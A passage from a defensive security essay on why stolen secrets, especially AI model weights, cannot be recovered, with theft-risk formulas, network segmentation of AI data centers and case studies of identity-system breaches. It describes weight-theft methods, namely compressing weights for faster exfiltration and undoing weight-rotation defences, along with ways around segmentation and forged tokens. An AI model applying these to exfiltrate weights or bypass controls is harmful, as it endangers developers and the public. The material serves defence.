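Most of the guideline's suggested metrics wouldn't answer the question either. Many measure what defenders have done, such as the share of sensitive data encrypted, the number of response plans written or the time since the last exercise. A company could score well on all of these and still lose the file. A more useful measure, which Ross and colleagues suggest for comparing alternatives, is the time an adversary takes to move across a system or an enclave before and after a change. They expect engineers to take such measurements in models, laboratories or test networks,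 and typically not in the live system.

A fair test of the storage cluster would give one skilled team the same administrator's account in replicas of the old and new designs, with a dummy file in place of the secret. The company could then compare how long each theft took, how much of the file got out and whether anyone noticed. The result would apply only to that team and that design, but unlike the framework's ratings, it would measure the design itself.

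## Why stolen secrets cannot be recovered

In the storage example, the designer ranked restoring the file last because a restored file leaves the thief's copy untouched. NIST's engineers ran into the same problem when they wrote a series of guides on data security. They could define recovery for altered data as rolling it back to a point before the attack, but they found no equivalent for leaked data. NIST's *Data Confidentiality* (2024) explains that no method guarantees the owner will get every copy back. The organization can deal with the financial and reputational damage and improve its defenses. For recovery, the guide only helps it find out how much leaked and how serious the leak is.

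The recovery goal in cyber resiliency is to restore work that an attack has interrupted. When an intruder copies a file, the original stays in place and the service keeps running, so there is nothing to restore.

### Uptime and secrecy in numbers

If intruders break into a service once every two years on average, and staff restore it in three days, the service is down for three days in about 730. It is up 99.6% of the time, which many customers would accept.

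Now suppose the service also holds a secret, and each break-in has a 10% chance of reaching it. Half a break-in per year times 10% gives an average rate of 0.05 thefts per year. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − exp(−rate × time),

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Over five years that is 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22%.

The formula calculates the chance of theft from the chance that the secret survives. If the secret has a 95% chance of surviving each year, its chance of surviving five years is 0.95⁵, about 77.4%. This is only approximate, because a break-in can happen on any day. Spreading the 5% annual risk over months, then days, then ever shorter intervals brings the five-year chance of survival closer to exp(−0.25), about 77.9%. The chance of theft is therefore about 22.1% over five years, 39% over ten and 63% over twenty.

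The table shows what happens when the company changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Uptime | Chance of theft within five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 22% |
| Staff restore the service in one hour | 99.99% | 22% |
| Break-ins happen every four years | 99.8% | 12% |
| Each break-in has a 5% chance of reaching the secret | 99.6% | 12% |
| The company needs the secret for only two and a half years | 99.6% | 12% |

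Faster repair improves uptime but does not make the secret any safer, because the formula depends only on the rate and the time. Halving either one has the same effect.

The formula assumes that break-ins occur at random, at a steady rate, and that each has the same chance of success. Those assumptions suit careless criminals better than state intruders, who pick a target and keep looking for what they came for. Against a group that stays for a year, a 10% chance of success per break-in may be far too low. Unlike an outage, the theft may also never be noticed, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

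### What an owner can do after a theft

Secrets differ in how much an owner can do once someone else has them.

| Secret | What the owner can do afterward | What the thief still has |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Replace them | Whatever the old ones already opened |
| Plans | Change them, or wait until they are out of date | Knowledge of how the owner thinks |
| Personal records | Watch for misuse and compensate people | The records, for as long as the people live |
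| Model weights | Release better models | A working model |

Replacing a key is usually easy, but some keys and the algorithms that use them are built into hardware. NSA (2026) warns of this problem in hardware roots of trust, the components that check whether a device's software is genuine. Their algorithms may be hard to update during the device's life, so the owner may have to replace the device.

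Stolen plans go out of date at very different speeds. A plan to buy another company loses most of its value when the buyer announces the deal, but the diagrams that Volt Typhoon took from a water utility stay useful until the utility rebuilds its control equipment.

The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the federal government's staff records, shows how little an owner can do about personal data once it is stolen. In 2015 OPM discovered intrusions that had begun at least a year earlier and that investigators overwhelmingly linked to China. One exposed the personnel records of about 4.2 million people and the other exposed 21.5 million background-investigation records, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). About 3.6 million people were in both sets, so 22.1 million people were affected. They included 1.8 million who had never applied for a government job,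 mostly applicants' spouses or partners, according to Sen. Warner's office (2025).

OPM (2015) announced a $133 million contract for three years of identity protection for victims, and Congress later extended the coverage to ten years. Even victims who never signed up for monitoring had theft insurance and help restoring their identity, according to OPM's *Service Update*. Government Executive's *10 years after OPM data breach, identity protection benefits for affected feds* (2026) puts the two contracts with the provider at $340 million and up to $416 million. Funding was due to end on September 30, 2026, and OPM decided not to extend the program, citing its cost and the very low number of claims. That August, lawmakers proposed lifetime coverage, according to DiMolfetta's *OPM breach victims could get identity protection for life* (2026).

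The low number of claims is only weak evidence that the thieves did little harm. Identity insurance pays for fraud, and a spy agency has little reason to open credit cards in officials' names. It has better uses for a list of people with security clearances and the details of their private lives, and insurance claims would not reveal those uses. Senator Mark Warner, who has pushed for lifetime coverage, said of such data, "you don't get it back."

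### How fast stolen weights lose value

Unlike stolen Social Security numbers, stolen model weights lose value as better models appear. How quickly they lose it is uncertain and depends on what the thief wants.

A thief who wants a commercial lead gains only the gap between the stolen model and the best one available legally. Suppose that gap is worth half as much each year. If r is the rate of theft, T the period in years and k equals 0.693 divided by the half-life, the expected loss as a share of the model's original value is

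r/(r + k) × (1 − exp(−(r + k) × T)).

At the earlier rate of 0.05 per year, the expected loss over five years is about 6.6% of the original value. If the model's value halves every three years, the loss is about 13%, and if it never falls, the loss is 22%. These half-lives are assumptions, but the loss varies enough with them that a company needs to estimate a model's half-life before deciding how much protection it deserves.

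A slow theft also yields less, because secrets lose value over time. If a model loses half its value each year, an intruder who takes 393 days to remove a two-terabyte model would get a little less than half its original value. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief could shrink a model sixteenfold or more with little loss of ability, which would cut the same theft to under a month.

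A developer can't count on stolen models becoming outdated, because it keeps putting newer models on the same servers, where an intruder who stays inside can take the latest one. The company's chance of losing at least one current model within five years is still 22%, however quickly each model ages.

A thief can also train the stolen model further or use its output to train other models. Some of its value then carries over to a newer model before the original goes out of date.

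Most importantly, a stolen model keeps its abilities when rival models improve. A copy that can find flaws in today's software will be less useful once vendors have fixed those flaws, perhaps with the help of stronger models. But a copy that can help someone make a biological weapon will be just as helpful in ten years, so the right half-life for that kind of harm may be close to infinite.

### Encrypted copies

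Stealing an encrypted file without its key does no harm until someone breaks the encryption.

NSA wrote on December 2, 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. The usual worry is that quantum computers could break some of today's encryption methods. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They withheld their methods and did not name the algorithms. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer and rest on different mathematics. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

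The weaknesses are in the mathematics and, as the companies put it, "have always existed." Anything protected by the affected methods that an intruder recorded last year is therefore as exposed as anything recorded today, and switching methods protects only what a company sends afterward. If a company switches in June 2027 and the last messages recorded before then must stay secret for five years, the old methods must resist attack until June 2032.

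Encryption of large files normally has two layers. A fast cipher scrambles the file with a secret key, and a slower public-key method protects that key while it travels between machines. The post-quantum standards replace the public-key layer, so the weaknesses are probably in that layer. If so, weights that someone recorded in transit between two data centers may be at risk, but a stolen backup would not be if its key was never sent using the public-key method.

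The owner of such a backup can still protect it after the theft by destroying every copy of the key before the thief gets one. The stolen file then stays unreadable for as long as the cipher remains unbroken. This works only if the owner stored the key away from the file, as the designer of the storage cluster did. Re-encrypting the copy the owner still has under a new key doesn't protect the stolen one, which still opens with the old key.

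### Fewer copies and shorter exposure

Most of what a defender can do to protect an unencrypted file has to happen before the theft, such as deleting surplus copies, as in the storage example. If the company keeps ten copies and the 10% chance that a break-in reaches the file is proportional to the number of copies, deleting six lowers that chance to 4% and the five-year risk from 22% to about 9.5%.

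In practice the gain would be smaller, because a patient intruder searches for whatever copies remain. A developer that sells access to a model can delete old backups and forgotten research copies, but not the copies it uses to serve customers.

Permanently taking a retired model offline shortens the exposure time in the formula. If a model is exposed for 18 months instead of five years, the risk falls to about 7%. Developers lose little by doing this with old models, but it doesn't protect the current one, which is usually the most valuable.

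Loading the weights file only when a job needs it accomplishes much less, because an intruder who is already inside can wait for the next job. If a company loads the weights once a day, an intruder who stays for 393 days, the average in the BRICKSTORM cases, has 393 opportunities. Short sessions can still help by limiting how much the intruder can read at a time.

### Altering and marking the weights

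Another idea, from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, is to keep changing the weights so that a slow thief collects pieces that don't fit together. Brown and colleagues examined how well this would work.

The method works because many different sets of numbers produce the same model. Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by 6 and then by 4. The defender can replace these with 12 and 2, and the result is still 24 times the input. A thief who copied the 6 before the change and the 2 after it would multiply the input by 12 instead of 24. Real models use large tables of numbers, or matrices, instead of single numbers. In the layers that decide which words the model should attend to, two matrices, W_Q and W_K, matter mainly through their product W_QᵀW_K. The defender picks a matrix O that has an inverse, multiplies W_K by O, and multiplies W_Q by the inverse of O's transpose.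 The product doesn't change, so neither does the model's behavior.

Because the product stays constant, the thief can also use it to convert each day's version into a standard form before sending anything out. Brown and colleagues tried part of this attack on one layer of a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They put the converted layer into an even smaller model, and it worked again after a few dozen training steps. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so they suggest that an attacker would go layer by layer.

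They also tried adding noise to the weights. This raised the error in the thief's conversion by nearly 50% and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 6%, but they expect a skilled attacker to filter the noise out. They conclude that the scheme is not enough by itself. It may still force the thief to do more computing on the victim's machines, where someone might notice, but it does nothing against a thief who copies the whole model between two changes.

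A forensic watermark, by contrast, helps after a theft rather than preventing it. The owner hides a small label in the weights that records when and where that copy existed. If the copy turns up, the owner can prove its origin and identify the server it came from. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer by very slightly changing randomly chosen weights. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip, so a company could give each server's copy its own label and update it often.

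They then retrained the marked weights on 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might do to adapt the model. Fewer than 3% of the hidden bits were wrong afterward, and an error-correcting code recovered the complete label. They rate the watermark the most promising of the three defenses they studied. The third defense is training that makes a model harder to compress.

The test was mild, though. The same researchers' compression attack discards most of the detail in a stolen model's weights, then retrains the model on a billion tokens, over 800 times as many as the test used. They don't report whether the label survives that attack, and they didn't test deliberate removal. The owner also needs access to the stolen weights to read the label. That would be easy if a criminal posted the model online, but a state that runs it on its own machines might never let anyone outside see the weights.

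### Courts and diplomacy

Legal action has the same weakness. A court can order a company to stop selling a stolen model or a hosting provider to take it down, and a watermark would be useful evidence in such a case. But a court can't compel a foreign intelligence service to delete a file, and nobody could check whether it had.

The U.S. government's settlement with victims of the OPM breach made $63 million available in 2022 to people who could show financial hardship, but paid out only $4.8 million to just over 5,000 of them, Government Executive reported. The rest went back to the Treasury.

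Sanctions, indictments and public accusations might deter future thefts, which would lower the rate in the formula. The Volt Typhoon case is not encouraging, because the group continued operating through another network after the FBI disrupted its routers.

Governments could also restrict a thief's supply of advanced chips, because stolen weights are useless without computing power. That might stop a thief from offering the model to millions of users, but it would probably have little effect on a small hacking team, since RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

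### The other three goals

Supporters of cyber resiliency can reply, with good reason, that recovery is only one of its four goals, and that a defender of secrets can still anticipate, withstand and adapt. Ross and colleagues count a loss of confidentiality among the damage a system should limit, and they apply the "constrain" objective specifically to critical assets, including those holding sensitive information. They also write that a system can withstand an attack nobody has detected, which is what a defender facing a dormant intruder needs.

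If withstanding an attack means keeping essential functions running, a company can meet that definition while its model's weights are stolen, because the model may keep answering customers as usual. The goal is useful for protecting secrets only if the company counts secrecy as an essential function. Withstanding an attack then means stopping the intruders before they get a complete copy out.

Interrupting a theft partway works better for protecting model weights than for protecting most secrets. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so stopping a theft halfway would prevent most of the harm. With a list of spies, losing even the first page is a serious loss, as is losing a single password.

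A developer can plan its response to a theft in advance. It can keep a record of where each copy of the model is and who holds its keys, so that it can destroy the right keys quickly. It can also agree with governments on whom to warn and what to tell them about the model's abilities.

Adapting reduces the risk to secrets that are still safe. Suppose the company discovers a break-in after two years, and its repairs halve the rate of theft for the remaining three. The five-year risk of theft falls from 22% to about 16%, but there is already a 9.5% chance that the secret was stolen before the repairs began.

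## Dividing the network to limit how far an intruder can go

Segmenting a network lowers the chance that a break-in reaches the company's secret, which matters because a theft can't be undone. That chance depends on which machines the intruder can connect to from the first one it compromises, and where it can go from those. Segmentation removes connections until few paths lead to anything valuable.

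### Mapping and cutting connections

Dividing a network starts with an inventory of which machines and programs need to communicate. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), planning guidance for US civilian agencies that any organization can use, suggests recording a system's traffic to get a first list and then checking that the list is complete. Recording misses rare connections, such as a yearly backup restore. If an intruder is already inside, it also captures the intruder's traffic, and staff who accept the list unchecked will write rules that allow that traffic. Someone should therefore give a reason for each connection before it goes on the final list.

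The next step is to draw a reachability graph, in which each machine is a point and an arrow from A to B means that A can open a connection to B. The graph has to show every connection the network permits, usually many more than the inventory lists as needed. To find a laptop's blast radius, an engineer marks every machine the laptop has an arrow to, then every machine those have arrows to, and continues until there are no new machines to mark. The result is a worst case, because it assumes that intruders can take over any machine they can connect to.

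Staff then block connections not listed as necessary in the inventory, beginning with those on the most routes to valuable machines. They do this by writing rules that allow only the listed connections. CISA suggests first running new rules in a permissive mode, which reports forbidden connections without blocking them, so that staff can find legitimate connections they forgot to list. Until staff turn on blocking, an intruder can still use every old route.

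Finally, staff test the segmentation by trying forbidden connections from inside each segment. They have to repeat the test as the network changes, since a new application can reopen a connection they had blocked.

CISA advises organizations to start with systems that are easy to separate and move on to critical ones as they gain experience. That order makes sense for an agency whose main worry is disrupting its own services. A company with one very valuable file has a reason to start with the system that holds it, though its staff will then make their early mistakes on that system.

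### One thousand machines

If a company has 1,000 machines on a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other, an intruder on one laptop can reach the other 999. If the company divides the network into 20 segments of 50 machines, with no connections between segments, the intruder can reach only 49 others.

Administrators still have to install updates, so they add a management server. Every machine contacts it for updates, and it can log in to every machine. An intruder who takes over the server can now reach all 999 machines again, in two steps instead of one. If p is the chance of taking over the server, the average number of machines within reach is

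49 + 950 × p,

where 950 is the number of machines outside the laptop's segment.

The table puts these figures into the earlier theft formula, with one break-in every two years. It assumes that each break-in starts on a random machine and that an intruder who can reach the file steals it.

| Network | Other machines within reach | Chance of theft within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 999 | 92% |
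| 20 segments | 49 | 12% |
| 20 segments and a shared server that the intruder always takes over | 999 | 92% |
| 20 segments and a shared server that the intruder takes over one time in ten | 144 on average | 30% |

Even a shared management server that blocks nine in ten break-in attempts more than doubles the risk. The company could run a separate management server in each segment, which would again limit an intruder to 49 machines and that segment's server. It would then have 20 servers to maintain, and the separation would fail if one administrator password opened them all.

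It also matters which machine opens the connection. If a management server opens every connection and accepts none from the machines it manages, an intruder on a managed laptop can't connect to the server. However, administrators who log in to the laptop may still leave credentials there for the intruder to steal.

Cutting most of the arrows doesn't guarantee a small blast radius. Suppose the company drops its segments and lets each machine connect to just three others, picked at random. The network then has 3,000 arrows instead of the flat network's 999,000, a cut of 99.7%. But an intruder who follows them from machine to machine will reach a share s of the network that solves

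s = 1 − exp(−3s).

The exponential is the chance that a given machine escapes. On average, three arrows point at each machine, and a share s of them come from machines the intruder holds. The machine escapes only if none of them do. Solving for s gives about 94%, so the intruder reaches about 940 machines, far more than the 49 reachable in a segmented network with 49,000 arrows.

Real networks are less random, and their arrows often end at a database that connects to nothing else. Many attempted steps also fail. If each arrow gives the intruder a 20% chance of taking the next machine, the spread usually dies out after one or two machines, so prompt updates and segmentation work well together against ordinary criminals. A state intruder with a valid administrator password has a much better chance at each step, so the company needs a network whose arrows don't form long chains.

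### Zones, workloads and one-way links

Most companies already have coarse zones, such as one for office laptops and one for servers, with a firewall between them. CISA calls this macrosegmentation. It is relatively easy to manage because 20 zones have only 380 possible one-way connections between them. However, an intruder can still move freely inside a zone.

Microsegmentation draws the boundary around a single application or workload, so that a web server can reach only its own database. The rules can also depend on the user and device requesting access, and the boundary may move as programs start and stop. These rules take work to maintain. If 1,000 machines each have their own segment, there are 999,000 possible one-way connections to allow or block. Blocking by default covers most of them, but staff must update the exceptions each time an application changes.

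CISA lists five types of places to enforce such rules and expects most organizations to combine several. It also advises planners to work out how an intruder could bypass each one, and to monitor any route they can't block. The last column of the table shows an obvious way to bypass each type.

| Where the rules run | Advantage | Drawback | A way around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers and firewalls | Reuses existing equipment and covers old machines | Limited information about users and programs | Move between machines on the same side |
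| Software on each machine | Still works when a laptop leaves the office | Staff must install and maintain it everywhere, and some devices can't run it | Gain administrator rights and switch it off |
| The platform that runs containers, which are packaged programs sharing one operating system | Fits automated software releases | May work on only one platform | Break out of the container |
| The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | Works with existing virtual machines | May work with only one hypervisor | Take over the hypervisor |
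| A cloud provider's controls | Ties in closely with cloud accounts and services | May work with only one provider | Steal a cloud administrator's account |

A data diode is a one-way link enforced by hardware rather than by rules that someone could change. In a typical design, an optical cable has a light source at the sending end and only a light sensor at the receiving end, so nothing can travel back. Even an intruder with every password in the company can't reverse the link without physical access to the hardware.

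A one-way link makes ordinary software harder to use. Most network programs require the receiver to confirm each piece of data, so the company needs a relay on each side to supply the missing replies. The sender can't detect lost data, so it has to send extra data to cover for errors. Staff also can't log in from the other side to fix a problem.

The direction of the link determines what it protects. A power plant can send readings out through a diode and stop anyone from sending commands in, but the link does not protect secrets, because an intruder already inside could send files out with the readings. A company guarding a secret needs the link to point inward. Data and software updates can then enter, as can malware, but nothing can leave. A developer can use an inward link for a model that it only stores or studies, but a model that answers customers must be able to send its answers out.

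### The four zones of an AI data center

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST published in July 2026, divides the computing environment into four zones, which designers can use as a starting point. Guo and Tomlinson adapted it from NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers. They note that AI data centers have no established security standards yet, and they intend the draft as groundwork for some.

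| Zone | What is in it | What it has to connect to |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login services, data transfer machines and the AI gateway, which receives customers' requests | The outside world, computing and storage |
| Computing | Machines full of accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models | Storage, access and one another |
| Storage | Training data and model files | Computing, and outside sources through the access zone |
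| Management | Job scheduling, accounts, monitoring and configuration | Everything |

The reachability graph of this map has two weak points. The first is the management zone, which resembles the shared server in the example because whoever controls it can reach the other three zones. The second is the gateway, which faces the internet and must pass requests to machines that have the model's weights loaded, so an intruder who takes it over is one step from the weights. An operator can't remove that connection but can restrict it so that the gateway can only submit prompts and can't, for example, open an administrator's session.

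Dividing the zones further is harder than dividing an office network. The computing zone's networks let thousands of accelerators work as a single machine. During training, the chips constantly exchange partial results, so every machine working on a job needs to reach the others. The smallest possible segment therefore contains all the machines on a job, which may number in the thousands.

Many of these networks also use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's operating system. It is fast, but firewall software in the operating system can't filter that traffic, so the network hardware has to enforce the restrictions instead.

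A wrongly blocked connection could also halt a training run that takes weeks. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the failure of one machine can do this. Hardware fails daily or even hourly at this scale, so software keeps moving work to other machines. The segments have to move with the work, which gives the software that assigns it control over the boundaries.

Network rules give only coarse control over shared storage. Data centers often keep raw data in object storage, which holds each item under its own identifier and offers essentially two operations, storing an item and fetching it. A network rule can determine whether a machine may contact the store, but not which items it may fetch. If model weights and training data are in the same store, only account permissions separate them. The operator can put the weights in a separate store, but this requires more equipment and slows the movement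 of data.

Virtualization lets network segments share hardware, and operators often run several customers' work on one server or even one accelerator. An attacker who escapes from a container or virtual machine onto the host can reach the other workloads on it without crossing any network boundary. Guo and Tomlinson also note that an accelerator may expose one customer's data to the next if the system hasn't cleared its memory properly.

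A reachability graph can easily omit baseboard management controllers, the small separate computers on servers' motherboards. Administrators use them from the management zone, over a separate network, to restart servers, change their startup settings and install firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. The controllers work independently of the operating system, and Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found ways to take them over remotely and move from them into the server. A graph of 1,000 servers therefore needs about 2,000 points, with an arrow from each controller to its server. If the controllers can all reach one another, they form a flat network that an intruder could use to bypass the segmentation between servers.

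A zero-trust approach may stop an attacker who has compromised a laptop or customer account from stealing the model. It probably would not stop one who has compromised a hypervisor, a management console or a controller, because these operate below the checkpoints or configure them. Guo and Tomlinson's claim that zero trust prevents theft of the model even after one component is compromised is therefore too strong. Other proposals in their draft, such as chips that verify a server's software before it starts, partly address the risk from these lower-level components.

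An operator can improve on the four basic zones by giving each one its own management console and stopping the controllers from contacting one another. This needs duplicate systems and more staff, and it slows repairs. It still leaves the computing zone largely open inside, so isolating the weights requires an enclave with stricter rules than the rest of the data center.

### The breach of MITRE's research network

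A breach at MITRE, whose engineers had recommended segmentation for years, shows how an intruder can get around it. The intruder attacked NERVE, an unclassified network that MITRE and its partners used for research and prototyping. MITRE attributed the attack to a Chinese state adversary. MITRE (2024) said that the same campaign had compromised over 1,700 organizations.

*Technical Deep Dive* (Crumpton, 2024) dates the first evidence of intrusion to December 31, 2023. The intruders exploited two previously unknown flaws in an Ivanti remote-access gateway and hijacked users' sessions, which got them past multi-factor authentication, the requirement for a second proof of identity. By January 4 they were using the gateway to contact several of the servers that ran NERVE's virtual machines, as well as vCenter, the console for those machines. They also browsed users' bookmarks and shared files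 to learn the network's layout. The next day they were working from an address inside NERVE with stolen administrator credentials.

In the terms of the earlier example, the internet-facing gateway had an arrow to the shared management server. The intruders exploited it within a week. On January 7 they installed the BRICKSTORM backdoor and created three virtual machines with names that followed MITRE's naming convention, deleting one the same day. They took data out of the network on January 19.

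Some of the virtual machines added new paths to the graph. Crumpton and Clancy (2024) explain in *Infiltrating Defenses* that the intruders placed rogue machines directly on the servers, bypassing vCenter, so the machines didn't appear in its inventory. Each had one network connection to the internet and another to NERVE's core administrative networks, bridging a boundary. A defender who drew the graph from vCenter's records would have missed these paths.

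Crumpton and Clancy find such machines by comparing two lists on each server, one of the machines registered with the management software and one of those actually running. A machine that is running but not registered needs investigation. The same principle applies to checking any segmentation, because staff who rely on a console's records can't detect an intruder who controls the console or works beneath it.

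MITRE couldn't contain the breach just by changing the firewall rules at NERVE's edge, because the network also connected to laboratories across the organization. According to MSSP Alert's *MITRE Shares Lessons Learned from Breach*, staff had to shut down the systems that provided access and isolate equipment in many labs. An inventory made before the breach would have been more useful than one made during it. MITRE had followed the vendor's and the government's advice on securing its Ivanti system but failed to detect the intruders' move into its virtual machines.

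The boundary around MITRE's corporate network apparently held. Between February and mid-March, the intruders sent a test signal to a domain controller on that network and tried to move into its systems, but Crumpton reports that they failed. MITRE said it had no indication of harm to its core network or its partners' systems. Crumpton doesn't explain what stopped the intruders, so it is unclear how much segmentation helped. In its public response, MITRE called for wider use of microsegmentation.

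### Other boundaries that intruders crossed

Other groups have attacked the devices that join segments. Since early 2025, Sygnia has tracked a China-linked espionage campaign that it calls Fire Ant. SecurityWeek reported that the intruders exploited a flaw from 2022 to take over load balancers, which spread traffic across several servers. These load balancers were connected to more than one network, and the intruders used them to reach systems that the victims thought were isolated. They also sent traffic through machines already trusted under the segmentation rules.

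Criminals use the management layer too. Google Cloud describes a group that tricks its way into staff accounts, takes control of a victim's Windows directory and moves from there to the console that manages its virtual machines. The group can then steal data and install ransomware from the servers that host those machines, where ordinary security software can detect little.

IMDA, Singapore's communications regulator, gives the usual advice in an advisory about the malware VSOCKpuppet, recommending strict segmentation between virtual machines and the interfaces that manage their servers. VSOCKpuppet communicates through a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host. Traffic on that channel never crosses the network, so a firewall can't block it. Defenders also need to fix the flaws that let an intruder take over the host.

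### How much does segmentation help?

There are few measurements of how much segmentation limits intruders. CISA writes that microsegmentation can significantly improve security, but doesn't say by how much. Its guidance describes how three agencies that adopted it planned and tested the change, but not whether intruders got less far afterward. The percentages in the 1,000-machine example are calculated from assumptions, not measured.

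Individual incidents don't settle the question either. Volt Typhoon took nine months to reach a server next to the control equipment at the water utility described earlier, but that doesn't show that any boundary slowed it down.

The group may have been content to wait. An intruder that wants a file has more reason to keep trying. In Operation Highland, for example, the intruders kept going until they reached a supposedly isolated network through a chain of machines.

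## Protecting the identity system that segmentation depends on

An intruder who can log in as someone allowed to cross between segments doesn't need to find a gap in the boundary. Anyone who controls the identity system can pose as an approved user or give new rights to an account they already hold, and their activity then looks like ordinary work at zero-trust checkpoints.

A firewall can admit only certain machines, whatever account is in use. But administrators often log in to the firewall's console through the same identity system, so an intruder posing as an administrator can change its rules. A data diode doesn't have this weakness because its hardware lets data flow in only one direction.

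### The parts and how a login works

| Part | What it does | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Directory servers, such as domain controllers | Hold accounts and scrambled passwords | The identity of anyone on the Windows network |
| Single sign-on service | Checks users once and confirms their identity to many applications | Entry to every application that relies on it |
| Token-signing keys | Sign those confirmations so that applications can recognize them | The ability to write confirmations for any user, from anywhere |
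| Cloud administrator roles | Create accounts, grant rights and set login rules | Control of all the organization's cloud accounts |
| Service accounts | Let programs log in to other systems | Whatever the program may do |

When an employee logs in, the single sign-on service checks the password and any second proof of identity. It then writes a token, a short message containing the user's name, the application and an expiry time, and signs it with a private key. The application checks the signature with the matching public key and admits the user, usually without contacting the sign-on service again.

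A thief who has the private key can create valid tokens on any computer without the user's password or second factor, so changing those doesn't help. NSA's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) points out that this attack doesn't exploit a flaw in the design of single sign-on. Cloud accounts are only as safe as the company server that confirms identities to the cloud service.

Programs that use service accounts can't tap a security key, so they usually prove their identity with stored secrets, which developers sometimes leave in published code. According to Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), attackers have used AI agents to search the code-sharing site GitHub for application secrets and then acted as those applications inside the victims' systems.

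### Forged tokens

In the SolarWinds campaign, Russia's foreign intelligence service used malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management software. CyberScoop reported that it breached nine US agencies and roughly 100 companies. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* describes how the intruders gained administrator rights on the victim's own network, then forged tokens to enter its Microsoft cloud. There they added their own credentials to existing applications so they could return without forging more tokens.

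The forgeries were hard to spot because the intruders signed them with the victim's real certificate, as Microsoft explained in its guidance for responders. The campaign came to light after the security company FireEye got an alert in late November 2020 that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Its chief executive, Mandia (2021), told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* that such alerts are common when popular new phones come out. Staff followed this one up anyway and learned that the employee had not registered a new phone. The intruders had taken the tools FireEye used to test its customers' defenses. Investigators then took the Orion software apart and found the malicious code.

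Storm-0558 stole a signing key from Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of government and industry experts, traces the group's forged login tokens to a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for personal accounts and had planned to retire in March 2021. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand and stopped in 2021 after a replacement caused a major cloud outage. Staff received no alert that an old key was still active.

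The key should not have opened business or government accounts, but Microsoft published the public keys for consumer and business accounts in one place. Its software also did not properly check which kind of key had signed a token. The stolen key could therefore open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group read mail at 22 organizations, including that of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and in 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

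The State Department noticed the intrusion in June 2023, about a month after the first known access. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual applications reading mailboxes. The alert depended on a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium license, which few if any other victims had. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated. Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen ordinary credentials, and took ten days to discover the forgery.

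Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. It later found no evidence of a dump containing the key, but did not correct its account publicly until March 2024. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the theft happened, and that the group might have taken other keys.

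### Real tokens in the wrong hands

Midnight Blizzard, the group behind SolarWinds, got into Microsoft's corporate email without forging a token. The group tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly and through home internet connections, to avoid being blocked (Microsoft, 2024). One password worked on an old test account that had no second factor.

The account was in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud identity service. From there the group took over a forgotten test application that had high privileges in the corporate tenant. It created more applications, made a new user to approve them, and used the old application to give the new ones access to mailboxes. The intruders read the email of some of Microsoft's senior leaders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024). They also reached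 source code and internal systems, as the Cyber Safety Review Board noted, which is the kind of access an AI developer has most reason to fear. Microsoft found the intruders on January 12, 2024, by reviewing logs of programs reading mail and comparing the activity with what it knew of the group.

In the largest such case of 2026, attackers used both trusted applications and AI agents. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other companies' computers, and its cloud backup product had access to customers' Microsoft tenants. In October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed an attack on the product to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) reported that the group had taken control of several of ConnectWise's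 application identities. The group then ran ARTEX, an open-source system of AI agents built for security testing.

The agents reached more than 2,250 tenants, making 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). Most of the targeting failed, but in several attacks the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing the target (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). An alert that waits over a weekend for an analyst would come far too late to stop such an attack.

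### A token that worked in every tenant

In 2025, the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that would have made all of this unnecessary. His *One Token to rule them all* describes "Actor tokens", which Microsoft's own services used to act on behalf of users. Exchange, for example, got a signed token valid for 24 hours and put it inside an unsigned message that specified the user and tenant.

An older interface to Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity service, accepted these messages without properly checking that the two tenants matched. Mollema obtained a token in his own test tenant and put another tenant's number in the outer message. He expected a refusal, but the interface returned an error because the user didn't exist in that tenant. When he supplied a real user's number, it returned that tenant's data. User numbers ran in sequence, so an attacker could have guessed one in minutes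 or hours, then looked up an administrator and acted as that person.

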